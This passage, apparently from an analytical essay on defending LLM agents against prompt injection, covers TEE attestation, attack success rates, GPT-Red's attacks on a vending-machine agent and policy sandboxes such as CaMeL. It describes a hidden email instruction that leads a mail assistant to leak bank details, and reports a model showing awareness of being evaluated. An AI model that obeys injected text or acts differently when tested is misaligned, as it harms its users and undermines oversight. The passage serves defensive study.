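| GPU memory | Not encrypted, but outside access blocked | Not clearly documented |
| PCIe, the link between CPU and GPU | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| NVLink, the link between GPUs | Not encrypted | Encrypted |

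The H100 leaves its memory unencrypted in confidential mode, as Chrapek and colleagues write. Asad and colleagues incorrectly write that this mode extends encryption to the H100's memory. The H100 uses hardware firewalls to block the CPU and other GPUs from its protected memory. NVIDIA considers the memory safe from common probing tools because it is in the same package as the processor.

It is less clear whether Blackwell GPUs encrypt their memory. Chrapek and colleagues say that the B100, a close relative of the B200, does, but they did not test one. In its release notes, NVIDIA (2025) states that another Blackwell product, the RTX PRO 6000, encrypts traffic to its external memory chips, but does not say this about the B200. A customer whose security depends on the B200 encrypting its memory should confirm this with NVIDIA first.

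When a model is too large for one GPU, NVLink carries data between the GPUs that share it. An H100 server can assign eight GPUs to one confidential virtual machine, but it does not encrypt the data passing between them. Blackwell encrypts this traffic for up to eight GPUs. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes a newer system, Vera Rubin NVL72, that extends the protected area to a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs.

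### What the protection costs

TEEs have slowed some older applications by hundreds of percent. Language models slow down much less, because they do a lot of calculation for each piece of data that crosses an encrypted boundary. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran each test twice on the same machine, once with the protection on and once with it off. The table shows how much the protection reduced throughput, which is the number of tokens (pieces of words) the model produces per second.

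| Source | Hardware | Model and setting | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | One Intel CPU, SGX | Llama2 7B | 4.8–6.2% |
| Chrapek and colleagues | One Intel CPU, TDX | Llama2 7B | 5.5–10.7% |
| Chrapek and colleagues | One H100 | Llama2 7B | 4.4–7.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Qwen3-8B, standard software | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Qwen2.5-72B, patched software, 256-token answers | Under 1% |
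| Asad and Grunseid | Four B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, patched software, 2,048-token answers | 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, patched software, 2,048-token answers | 2.8–3.6% |
| NVIDIA | B300 server | Qwen3.5-397B, patched software | 1.0–7.5% |

The baseline for the CPU TEE figures is a machine without virtualization, so part of the TDX loss comes from using a virtual machine. Spreading the model over two CPUs raised the TDX loss to between 12% and 24%. Even so, a confidential H100 cost up to twice as much per token as a confidential CPU when it handled few requests at a time, and the two cost about the same at 128 requests.

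The losses of 34–39% come from the software that serves the model. Normally, the CPU copies each new token back from the GPU while the GPU works on the next one. In confidential mode, the software has to wait for each copy, which leaves the GPU idle. The patches move the copying to a separate worker. They were not yet standard when Asad and Grunseid ran their tests, so a customer who switches on confidential mode without them could see the higher losses.

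Another cost arises whenever the CPU submits work to the GPU, because the command channel is encrypted too. On a B200, each submission took 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.45. Qwen3.5-9B needed about 185 submissions for every step in which it produced tokens, which should add

185 × 12.25 µs ≈ 2.27 ms

to each step. The measured step went from 4.51 to 6.79 ms, an increase of 2.28 ms. The CPU can avoid most of this by bundling many submissions into one. In a synthetic test, bundling everything cut the slowdown from a factor of 2.41 to 1.04.

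Encrypting NVLink reduced the speed of copying between GPUs by 11% to 18%, and software cannot remove this slowdown. GPUs exchange the most data per token of output while they read the prompt, so performance drops most when answers are short. On eight B200s, with 1,024 tokens of input, the loss was 14.4% for answers of 256 tokens and 1.1% for answers of 2,048. A mail assistant that reads a week of emails and writes a brief summary is closer to the 256-token case. Training also involves heavy traffic between GPUs, and training steps took 11% to 13% longer in two tests on eight B200s and 24% longer in a third that used a low-precision number format.

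Everyone who took these measurements has some connection to a seller. Intel supported the work of Chrapek and colleagues, Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which develops confidential computing software, and NVIDIA makes the GPUs. NVIDIA claims 98% of normal performance in its headline, although its own results range from 92.5% to 99%. Still, the three studies' results are broadly consistent, and Asad and Grunseid published unfavorable figures along with favorable ones. For a well-configured service, the slowdown is small enough that it is unlikely to decide the case for or against hardware-rooted trust.

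### When many machines share the work

A large service runs on many machines and moves programs among them. Kubernetes, which is widely used to manage such clusters, has a control plane that decides which machine runs each program. When a cloud provider operates the control plane, customers cannot attest it.

C8s, Confidential.ai's design for this situation, treats the control plane as untrusted. The control plane can request that a machine run any program, but software inside the TEE compares the program's hash with a signed list and blocks anything not on it, following the principle of fail-safe defaults. A certificate service, which also runs in a TEE, gives decryption keys only to programs that pass attestation. A hostile control plane can therefore stop the service, but it cannot insert a program that reads the emails.

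The certificate service signs a list of the TEEs' public keys, so users do not have to check every machine themselves. A user's computer can encrypt a request so that any TEE on the list can read it, which lets the service move work freely when a machine fails. Each additional TEE adds only about 64 bytes to the request.

Asad and colleagues put the service's own staff and the cloud provider's administrators outside the trust boundary. They trust whoever houses the machines not to attack them physically, since researchers with physical access have defeated current TEEs. In most clouds the same company houses the machines and runs the hypervisor, so C8s relies on a fine distinction between the provider's data-center staff, who are trusted, and its system administrators, who are not.

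### What attestation proves

A valid quote shows that a genuine processor loaded software with a particular hash. That is enough to expose a substituted program, outdated firmware, or a GPU in developer mode, where performance counters stay on and could reveal what the GPU is doing.

However, the hash only identifies the software. Somebody still has to find out whether the software is safe, by inspecting it or by trusting someone who has. If the approved version contains a bug, its hash is the one that passes. As Asad and colleagues acknowledge, an attacker can exploit such a bug inside a TEE just as well as outside. Doing so after startup leaves the original measurement unchanged.

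The supplier's email exploits the same limit, because it arrives as data long after the processor has measured the assistant's software. If the model follows the hidden instruction and forwards the bank details, every check in the seven steps still succeeds. Monitoring software on the host does not help because, as with Cowork, it cannot see inside the virtual machine.

The company also has to trust the manufacturers. NVIDIA designs the GPU, signs its firmware, publishes the reference values used to verify it and offers a service that does the verification. Customers can run the verification software themselves, but they still depend on NVIDIA for the rest. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of separation of privilege would divide these roles among several parties. Trusted execution environments (TEEs) also do not fully prevent side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from indirect evidence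 such as how long operations take.

Attestation is most useful when combined with other defenses. Fixed rules on tool calls protect the company only if nobody has replaced the program that enforces them. When that program runs on a rented machine, an attestation quote lets the company confirm remotely that it is still the approved version.

### Attesting what was done to a model

A customer or regulator often wants to know something more specific than which software is running, such as whether a model achieved the score its vendor claims on a public test. The vendor may refuse to hand over the weights for checking. PAL\*M, which Chantasantitam and colleagues built on TDX and an H100, lets the vendor prove the claim without revealing the model.

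The software inside the confidential virtual machine runs the test itself. It computes hashes of the model, the test data and the resulting score, and the processor includes them in its quote. The quote then supports the statement

score = Eval(model, tokenizer, test data),

where the tokenizer is the program that splits text into tokens. The customer compares the hash of the test data with one from a trusted source and checks that the quote names the approved evaluation software. The same method can show that a model came from a particular fine-tuning run, or that a particular model gave a particular answer. If the hash of the model matches, a customer can link the two and establish that the fine-tuned model wrote the answer.

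Large sets of training data complicate this, because they may not fit in protected memory. The software has to read records from a disk that the operator controls, so the operator could change a record after the software has checked it. PAL\*M therefore hashes each record at the moment of use. But training usually reads records in random order, and an ordinary running hash would depend on that order. PAL\*M uses a multiset hash instead:

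MSH(M) = ∏ h(b)^(M_b).

PAL\*M hashes each record b that the software reads into a number h(b) and multiplies these numbers modulo a large prime, including a record's number once for each time it was read. If the software reads record a twice and record b once, the result is h(a)² × h(b), regardless of the order of the reads. To stop the operator from swapping two records, PAL\*M attaches each record's position to it before hashing.

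The resources needed for a proof depend on how much computation it covers. These are the running times in the confidential virtual machine, with and without PAL\*M. The first three tests read their data from disk in this way.

| Operation | Without a proof | With a proof |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating statistics on a large collection of books | 332 min | 577 min |
| Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B | 258 min | 262 min |
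| Testing Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam | 7.8 min | 8.8 min |
| Answering one prompt with Llama-3.1-8B | 14.5 s | 43.3 s |
| Answering 50 prompts in one session with Llama-3.1-8B | 227 s | 256 s |

Proving a single answer is slow mainly because the software has to hash the whole model first. In a 50-prompt session, it does this only once. Chantasantitam and colleagues report overheads of under 11% for common operations, but they divide the extra time by the total time, including the proof. The 50-prompt session took 13% longer than it would have without the proof.

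Formal verification of the protocol showed that an operator cannot forge or replay a proof. This result depends on the hardware working as described, and the analysis did not cover side channels or physical attacks.

A proof of this kind shows that a calculation took place, but the calculation may still be a poor test of the model. A model could earn a high, attested score for resisting prompt injection on a weak set of attacks. In the case of the supplier's email, PAL\*M could prove which model read it and what the model answered. That would help the company investigate the leak but would not have prevented it.

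## Can a trained model be a trusted component?

A weak test of resistance to prompt injection does the most harm where the model is part of the trusted computing base. If the mail assistant has all the worker's access rights and nothing else checks its tool calls, only the model's judgement stops it from sending the bank details outside the company.

### A check that fails one time in a hundred

Christodorescu and colleagues object that a model makes the trusted computing base probabilistic. They compare the model to the no-execute bit, which marks memory as data so the processor never runs its contents as code. Defences against memory bugs depend on that bit working every time. They warn, as Willison did, that attackers can exploit the 1% of cases that a 99% reliable check gets wrong. Nobody can prove that a model will always enforce a policy, and attackers can search efficiently for harmless-looking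 inputs that get past it. Christodorescu and colleagues suspect provable defences may be impossible on a probabilistic base.

They also mention that a model can answer the same input differently each time, because the software around it picks each word partly at random. On its own, this seems to me the least important part of the objection, because a developer can switch the randomness off. An input that fools the model will then fool it every time, and the main difficulty is that nobody knows which inputs those are.

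If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

For p = 0.01 and n = 100, this is 1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%. The attacker's chances pass 50% at the 69th attempt. Cutting p to 0.0001 reduces the chance over 100 attempts to 1%, but 10,000 attempts bring it back to 63%, and an attacker can send that many emails for almost nothing.

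Real attack attempts are rarely independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports the security firm Gray Swan's results for a 2025 Anthropic model. Strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the last two figures would have been 38% and 99%.

One likely reason is that some situations are much easier to attack than others. Suppose half of all situations are immune and the other half fail on 2% of attempts, for an average of 1%. After 100 attempts in each situation, the attacker has succeeded in 43% of them, compared with 63% if every situation had the same 1% failure rate. But in the vulnerable half the figure is 87%, so the lower overall figure doesn't help a company whose assistant is in that half. An attacker who can tell the two halves apart will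 target only the vulnerable one.

Assuming that attacks are independent can also make the risk look too small, because attackers learn from failure. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to attack its other models. In one experiment, GPT-Red received a description of an agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It refined its attacks on a simulation and then used them on the real agent. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item, order a new item costing over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. Most of the failed attempts happened in the simulation, where the machine's operator would never have noticed them. Attacks on different companies may not be independent either, since an email that fools one company's assistant may fool every assistant built on the same model.

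### What the forgeability theorem proves

Bhattarai and Vu base their proof about the limits of training on a definition. A system separates commands from data if it has a function

prov: I → {command, data}

that labels every input in I and meets three conditions. The label must come from an authenticated channel or a fixed property of the format, and never from what the text says. The system must be able to check the label before anything runs, and no input labelled as data may trigger an operation reserved for commands.

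Bhattarai and Vu's theorem concerns systems that fall short of this, where trusted and untrusted text reach the model in a single stream and only the text's content and the model's own computation determine what counts as a command. They claim that for every such system, some text has a non-zero probability of making the model treat an outsider's words as a trusted instruction. Their proof is a sketch. They argue that a separation learned from content is a rule of thumb about text that the attacker writes, so the attacker can imitate whatever features the rule relies on, including the markers that show where the system message begins.

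The argument clearly works in one case, when a classifier receives only the text of a request. Suppose the worker types a request to forward the bank details to a certain address, and the supplier's email contains the same sentence. The classifier must treat both alike, so if it ever accepts the request from the worker, it will also accept it from the supplier.

But a model usually receives more than the sentence. The harness can put a reserved symbol at the start of each part of the input and remove that symbol from all outside text. The supplier then cannot reproduce the sequence that a real request from the worker would create, so a short ordinary program could tell the two apart perfectly. Training might or might not produce a model that can do the same, but the sketch gives no reason why it could not. If the reserved symbol counts as authenticated provenance, the theorem does not cover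 this harness; otherwise, the proof has a gap.

The conclusion probably holds anyway, because a language model normally gives every possible next word some probability, however tiny. Unless the software discards unlikely words, any input can therefore produce any output, including the tool call that forwards the bank details, even if nobody has ever attacked the system.

A non-zero probability of failure rules out a guarantee, but that probability could be one in two attempts or one in a trillion. Hardware has the same defect, since a stray particle can flip a bit in memory, yet few people would exclude processors from the trusted computing base for that reason. Bhattarai and Vu write that the theorem does not imply that every deployment will be compromised or that training doesn't help. The theorem also doesn't establish how often a trained model fails, which can only be found by measurement.

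They extend the argument to models that review other models, if the reviewer reads the same mixed text. The argument applies only partly to Claude Code's classifier, because it does not receive tool results. It still reads the agent's tool calls, and the agent may have copied an outsider's words into them.

### Attackers who can revise their attacks

Early measurements of defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections were badly misleading. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined twelve published defences. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of them. When the researchers tuned their attacks to each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. These figures no longer describe current models, but they show how little a developer learns from testing a defence against a fixed list of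 attacks, or against weak attacks designed without that defence in mind.

Guo and colleagues tested their instruction-hierarchy training against people who could revise their attacks. They hired 127 remote workers in the United States, with qualifications ranging from high-school diplomas to doctorates. Each worker attacked up to ten combinations of a model and a type of task. The successful attackers on each combination split a bounty, usually $510, so harder combinations, which fewer people broke, paid each of them more.

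| Model | Tasks | Average attempts per task | Tasks broken | Success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 271 | 32.84 | 36.2% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5-Mini after training | 265 | 52.39 | 11.7% | 0.4% |
| The same, with an output monitor | 268 | 43.08 | 7.1% | 0.2% |

Robustness, the share of tasks that withstood attack, rose from 63.8% to 88.2% with training. (The table's 11.7% would give 88.3%, presumably because of rounding.) The attackers made more attempts against the trained model and still succeeded less often. The monitor is a second copy of the trained model that checks each answer, and the researchers counted an attack as failed if the monitor flagged the answer.

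There were only 19 kinds of task, so the 265 "tasks" in the second row apparently include many workers attacking the same kind. If so, 11.7% is roughly one worker's chance of success. A company on the internet faces many attackers, and the chance that at least one of them succeeds is higher. The tasks were also simple, such as guarding a PIN, and did not involve an agent with access to a mailbox.

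Automated attackers may be stronger still. Guo and colleagues took a version of GPT-5 that no longer refused harmful requests and trained it to attack the finished model, which they left unchanged. The attacker's success rate started low and gradually rose. Adding the monitor lowered that rate, although the same kind of monitor had barely helped the trained model on fixed tests. OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human red-teamers on a set of scenarios in which an agent based on GPT-5.1 reads hostile material. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the humans in 13%. A model tested only by human attackers may therefore look safer than it is.

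### Direct attacks and attacks through tools

In a direct attack, the user tries to override the developer's or provider's instructions. In an indirect attack, the hostile text arrives through a tool, as the supplier's email does. Model developers publish results for both in system cards, which are reports on a model's tests and safeguards. The rates for the two kinds of attack can differ by more than a factor of ten.

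TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks and 3.77% of its indirect attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship model in July 2026. Indirect attacks succeeded slightly less often against two smaller models in the same family, at 3.32% and 2.94%, so a more capable model isn't necessarily harder to fool. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports much lower rates for Sol's successor. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Anthropic's results on a Gray Swan benchmark of indirect attacks that OpenAI also uses.

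| Model | Direct attacks, per attempt | Indirect attacks, per attempt | Indirect attacks, within 15 attempts (Gray Swan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.05% | 3.77% | 27.0% (OpenAI), 20.0% (Anthropic) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.01% | 0.21% | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | | 0.5% (Gray Swan) | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | | 0.2% (Gray Swan) | 2.0% |

The two results for Sol in the last column show that the companies' tests differed, so the table does not show that Opus 5 is four times as robust as Astra. The nearly equal per-attempt rates for Astra and Opus 5 aren't comparable either, because the attacks came from different sources.

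Astra's improvement over Sol also depends on who attacks. The attack success rate fell by a factor of 18 for GPT-Red's indirect attacks, but only by a factor of about three on Gray Swan's benchmark. Much of this difference may arise because OpenAI used GPT-Red's approach to train Astra, although the tests also differ in that GPT-Red's counts single attempts and Gray Swan's counts fifteen. I would give more weight to the smaller improvement, because an outside attacker will not resemble the one used in training.

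The rate also varies with the agent's task, so a company cannot apply a rate measured in coding to its mail assistant. VentureBeat reports that an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, the attack succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. Anthropic's extra safeguards lowered the 200-attempt figure to 57.1%. VentureBeat also reports that an adaptive attacker succeeded on 7.03% of single attempts against Opus 4.8 in coding, which safeguards cut to 2.09%.

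The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Opus 5's browser agent in 129 scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of real ones, the true failure rate could still be as high as 2.3%, at 95% confidence.

A trusted component can also fail without prompt injection. A model can leak a company's bank details through its own mistake, with the same result as if a hostile email had caused the leak. OpenAI tested its models on realistic office software, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions. Under the default policy on when to ask the user for confirmation, Astra caused an unintended outcome, such as a data leak or an unauthorised purchase, in 3.0% of cases, down from 8.0% for Sol. OpenAI deliberately made these tests difficult, so 3.0% is not the rate in everyday use.

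### The reply

People who would trust the model can point to falling attack success rates. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), attacks through search results and function calls succeeded 57.7% of the time against GPT-5.1, 43.2% against GPT-5.2, 30.3% against GPT-5.4 and 9.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. On an easier test, using connected apps, the rate fell from 35.1% to zero. By the time it released Astra, OpenAI had retired both tests because recent models did too well on them. OpenAI also reports that GPT-Red's training left ordinary capabilities intact and did not make the model refuse legitimate requests, as earlier training had.

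Deterministic code can fail too. The command gate's theorem assumes that the gate is implemented correctly, but programmers make mistakes. Among the eleven real attacks that Christodorescu and colleagues review, several involved a missing check or a trusted part that the attacker could tamper with, as well as a misled model. A bug in a gate can be worse than a weakness in a model, because an attacker may be able to exploit it every time until someone fixes it.

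However, a programmer who finds a missing check can add it, and can sometimes prove that no input gets past it, while retraining a model gives no such assurance. Early on, GPT-Red found a class of direct attack that OpenAI calls "Fake Chain-of-Thought"; the name suggests text that imitates the model's own reasoning. The attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1. OpenAI says that after several rounds of training, its success rate against Sol is "below 10%". That is a large improvement, but a software repair would normally be expected to stop the attack completely.

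The best argument for trusting the model is that it can judge cases no rule covers. The policies that CaMeL, FIDES and Kairos use let a summary with a false account number go to Dana, whereas a model might notice that the number looks wrong. Accepting this argument doesn't require letting security depend on the model alone. Christodorescu and colleagues suggest using reliable outside information to correct a model's decisions, and cite SkillFence, a system that checks a voice assistant's interpretation against the user's browsing history and installed apps. For the mail assistant, ordinary software could compare any account number in the summary with the one in the company's payment records. The model would still write the summary, but catching a wrong account number would no longer depend on its judgement.

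### What would settle the matter

A company can work out what failure rate it needs. Suppose it expects 1,000 hostile emails a year and accepts a 1% chance that at least one succeeds. If the attempts are independent, the model can fail on at most about one in 100,000. Astra's rate for indirect attacks, 0.21%, is about 210 times that limit.

To show with 95% confidence that a model meets this target, a tester would need about 300,000 independent attacks without a single success. An automated attacker could produce that many, but the result would cover only attacks like the ones it tried. A stronger test would let outsiders choose their own methods, allow them thousands of attempts per scenario, and publish the results for each scenario. If the success rate stayed near zero in every scenario regardless of the attackers' effort, the case for trusting the model would be much better than it is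 now. If the rate kept rising in some scenarios, as it did for Guo and colleagues' trained attacker, the objection would still apply to any agent in a similar setting. Developers would also have to use the same test, so that one model doesn't get 20.0% on one test and 27.0% on another.

Tests alone may not be enough to show that a model can be trusted, because models sometimes detect them. When OpenAI replayed coding tasks from its own staff, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 8.83% of cases, compared with 0.75% in the original work. Records from real use would help if they counted both the hostile inputs an agent received and those that succeeded. The same records for command gates and interpreters would show whether their bugs let through more or fewer attacks than a model's errors do, and how long each kind of flaw remains exploitable.

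## Can the policy be written, and what does it cost?

Even a bug-free command gate or interpreter protects only as well as its policy, which someone has to write. For a phone app, the developer picks permissions from a fixed list and the user sees them at installation. The app does a fixed set of jobs, so an analyst can read its code and check that it needs each permission. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that an agent has no comparable developer and no code to read. It works from a request in ordinary language, which the user may change halfway through.

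### Two requests about one issue

Their example uses GitLab, a website where programmers keep code and discuss numbered problems, called issues. A user tells an agent that controls a web browser to "comment on GitLab issue 745 that we're done". The agent needs to open issue 745 and write in its comment box. It should have no other access to GitLab or the browser session, because otherwise it could do whatever the user's login permits.

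The user then types "summarize issue 745 for me". Let P₁ and P₂ be the least rights that the two requests need:

- P₁ = {open issue 745, comment on issue 745};
- P₂ = {open issue 745}.

If the system only adds rights, the agent ends up with P₁ ∪ P₂ = P₁ and can still comment while it reads text that strangers wrote. A hostile comment on the issue could then make the agent post something in the user's name. The system therefore has to withdraw the right to comment, although the user never mentioned commenting.

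Adding rights is harder. If the user next asks for a reply to the last comment, the agent needs more rights, but the strangers' text is already in its context. Erasing the context and deriving a new policy from the request alone is the safe course, but the agent then loses what it has read. If it keeps the context, hostile text may influence the new policy. Christodorescu and colleagues hope for policy languages that a program can analyze formally to calculate how each new rule changes the agent's total rights. Such a program could report that a rule adds the right to comment, but it couldn't determine whether the user wants that.

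### Clicks, intentions and web requests

Even a user who knows exactly which rights the agent needs has to express them in terms that software can check. A browser agent acts through clicks and keystrokes, so a rule might allow a click at one spot on the screen. That rule stops working when GitLab moves the button, and may then allow a click on whatever replaced it. The instruction "Only tell them we're done" states what the user wants, but no ordinary program can tell whether a click obeys it. Security researchers call this mismatch the semantic gap.

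ceLLMate, a sandbox for browser agents, applies its rules to the requests that the browser sends to websites over HTTP, the web's standard protocol. Whatever the agent clicks, its comment reaches GitLab as a request to add a comment. A rule can allow that request for issue 745 and refuse a request to close the issue. ceLLMate relies partly on website developers to supply information about their sites, so it needs their cooperation. Someone also has to translate the user's sentence into a list of permitted requests, and Christodorescu and colleagues list doing this automatically as an open problem.

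CaMeL and FIDES avoid the gap by assuming that the agent's tools already have clear meanings, as `send_mail` does.

### What CaMeL costs in work and tokens

Many researchers have measured how CaMeL affects an agent's performance, because they compare their own defences with it. Its developers, Debenedetti and colleagues, report that it solved 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with a strong model, against 84% for an undefended agent. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, repeat the developers' figures for GPT-4o, a weaker model from 2024, because they could not fully reproduce the developers' results. With GPT-4o, CaMeL completed 53.6% of the tasks without attacks, plus or minus about ten points, while the undefended agent completed 83.0%. Under attack, CaMeL was slightly ahead, at 54.5% against 50.0%, because 57.7% of the attacks on the undefended agent succeeded.

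Most later runs produced lower figures. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that CaMeL completed 29 of the 97 tasks, with no successful attacks in 629 attempts, and *AgentSys* (2026) reports 30.0%. In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) ran CaMeL on 15 open-weight models, most of them small enough to run on a single computer.

| Who ran CaMeL | Model | Tasks completed with CaMeL | Undefended |
|---|---|---|---|
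| CaMeL's developers | A stronger model than GPT-4o | 77% | 84% |
| CaMeL's developers | GPT-4o | 53.6% | 83.0% |
| Nikolaou and colleagues | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50.5% | |
| Hempel and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | 38.0% | 82.7% |
| Xu and colleagues | 15 open models | 24.9% | 59.4% |

The figures below 50% all come from researchers presenting a rival defence, who had less reason to tune CaMeL carefully. Nikolaou and colleagues, who build on CaMeL, completed about half the tasks. The models also differ, so the table can't separate the effect of tuning from the effect of the model.

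Token use is harder to summarise. Bhagwatkar and colleagues write that, with GPT-4o, the median task needed 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens under CaMeL. Their table gives different ratios. Median input rose from 2,004 tokens to 3,643, a factor of 1.8, and mean input rose from 3,764 to 13,463, a factor of 3.6. The 2.82 may be the median of the ratios for individual tasks, which need not equal the ratio of the medians. The mean is much higher than the median because a few tasks use very many tokens. On the open models, Xu and colleagues counted 93,700 tokens per task instead of 28,000, partly because a program that fails to run can be repaired up to ten times.

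*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies the design to agents that operate a desktop. On 17 tasks, output rose from about 13,000 tokens without the defense to 456,000 with it. The defended agent could make five attempts at each task, which probably accounts for part of the increase.

The best indication of why tasks fail comes from Nikolaou and colleagues, who ran CaMeL and their extension of it, CaMeLoT, on the same 97 tasks. CaMeL completed 49. In another 22, both systems let the plan run, but it did not do what the user had asked. Both blocked the plan in 17 more. The remaining nine succeeded only under CaMeLoT, mostly because CaMeL refused them over facts known only at run time. CaMeL therefore lost similar numbers of tasks to planning mistakes and policy refusals.

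### Forty new cases

In *The Devil is in the Context*, Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026) compared CaMeL with simpler defences on a newer model, GPT-5.6-Luna. They paired each of the 40 tasks in AgentDojo's office suite with a randomly chosen attack. None of these attacks succeeded, even with no defence. A second model then rewrote each case so that the attack took effect only under a stated condition, concerned the same topic as the user's task, and changed the content of an action without changing which tools the agent used. The false account number in Dana's summary has the last two properties.

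With no defence, seven of the 40 new attacks (17.5%) succeeded. Three (7.5%) succeeded against PromptArmor, which uses a language model to find and remove injected instructions, and one (2.5%) succeeded against CaMeL. The agent completed 90% of the users' tasks with PromptArmor and 27.5% with CaMeL. A small trained detector also let three attacks through, but the agent completed only 40% of the tasks with it.

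Each case is worth 2.5 percentage points, so the difference between one successful attack against CaMeL and three against PromptArmor could easily be chance. The 95% confidence intervals run from about 0.1% to 13% for CaMeL and from 2% to 20% for PromptArmor. The difference in completed tasks, 11 with CaMeL and 36 with PromptArmor, is far too large to be chance. The test is good evidence that CaMeL greatly reduces the number of tasks completed on this suite, but it can't show which of the two is more secure.

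The attackers also had no chance to revise these attacks. Bhagwatkar and colleagues built a similar filter, in which a model rewrites each tool result to remove suspicious instructions. The filter stopped every attack in their standard AgentDojo test, and the agent still completed 74.1% of tasks when nobody attacked it. When an automated attacker could adapt its text to the filter, some attacks succeeded.

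### One policy for every task

A company could use one policy for all requests instead of writing one for each. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) measures how much ordinary work this blocks. Its design applies Saltzer and Schroeder's separation of privilege. A planner drafts actions, a gate judges them against 17 fixed rules, an executor runs those that pass, and an auditor reviews the log.

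Jing's 313 test cases include 54 ordinary tasks, 74 openly dangerous operations and 117 disguised dangerous commands that could run. The rest involve deliberate faults or tampering with approved actions. The table shows the main results for six of the eight variants Jing compared.

| Variant | Ordinary tasks completed | Disguised commands that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 100% | 98.3% |
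| Gate that checks the text of commands | 100% | 43.6% |
| Gate that accepts only structured requests | 100% | 22.2% (of 18 cases) |
| All four roles | 100% | 30.8% |
| All four roles, with a second check of the file before it runs | 100% | 30.8% |
| The previous variant in an operating-system sandbox | 79.6%, corrected to 88.9% | 7.7% |

The second check targets files that someone alters after approval. It raised the share of tampering attempts blocked from 61.3% to 90.3%.

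Only the sandbox stopped any ordinary work. Jing simulated it for these tests, and the simulation refused 11 of the 54 ordinary tasks. Five were refused because the simulation wrongly treated reading a file as writing one. Jing traces the other six to a mismatch between the gate's policy, which allows writing in the workspace and the temporary folder, and the sandbox's, which allows it only in the session's working folder.

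The gate's rules block little legitimate work partly because they allow a broad range of actions. Even in the sandbox, 23.0% of the openly dangerous operations went ahead when every doubtful action was counted as approved, as might happen if the agent approved its own requests. Jing wrote both the rules and the test cases, so a company whose staff do work that Jing did not foresee should expect more refusals.

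### Policies written by models

A language model is the obvious choice for writing a policy to fit each task because it can read the request. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) considers plain-language permissions easy to write and useful for describing a task, but too imprecise to serve as the only policy. *Progent* (2025) therefore has a model turn the request into formal restrictions. The model removes tools the task does not need and limits the arguments of the others. It can also update the restrictions after a tool call, when hostile text may already be present, as in the GitLab example.

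Xu and colleagues found that these policies were sometimes too loose and sometimes too strict. Across their 15 models, Progent let 676 of 13,935 attacks succeed, and it reduced task completion from 59.4% to 43.8% when there was no attack. CaMeL let only 20 attacks succeed, but with one model, 68% of attempts produced no program that could run. A model's mistakes let attacks through when it writes the permissions, but mostly just leave the task unfinished when it writes CaMeL's program under fixed policies.

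The paper's own system, CapLite, uses ordinary code instead of the model to derive the policy from the tool descriptions. An action goes ahead only if the user's request states its recipient, amount or destination exactly, or the user confirms it. No attack succeeded, and the agent completed 28.1% of tasks, slightly more than with CaMeL, using less than a fifth of the tokens. But the rule is strict. If the user types "Dana" and the mail tool requires an email address, CapLite has to ask for confirmation, because the address appears only in the company directory.

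CaMeLoT gives the model a smaller part. The model proposes rules in ten fixed forms, and ordinary code rejects any that name an unknown tool and translates the rest into logic. One form allows only the side effects that the user requested:

AG ¬⋁_(u ∉ A) call_u,

which means that the plan never calls a tool u outside the permitted set A. Here u ranges over tools that change something. For the first GitLab request, A would contain only the tool that posts comments, and for the second it would be empty. CaMeLoT checks the plan before any tool runs, so a rejected plan wastes no tool calls. The code can catch a malformed rule, but it would accept a well-formed rule that misreads the request.

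A company also needs rules that no request can change. In one of Nikolaou and colleagues' tests, the user asked the agent to disconnect a computer from the network and skip the approval because time was short. A policy derived faithfully from that request would have let the agent disconnect the computer without approval, but CaMeLoT rejected the plan because a standing rule required approval.

### Asking the user

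When a policy blocks something legitimate, the system usually asks the user to approve it. CaMeL blocked at least 17 of the 97 tasks in Nikolaou and colleagues' test. At that rate, a worker who gave an agent 20 tasks a day would have to approve three or four exceptions, which is manageable if the worker reads them.

There is good reason to doubt that users can judge permission requests well. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites earlier research in which few people paid attention to app permission screens or understood them. It adds that an agent's action may not itself contain the information a user needs to judge it. If the mail assistant asks whether it may write to Acme's new contact, the worker sees an address but can't tell from it whether Acme really supplied it.

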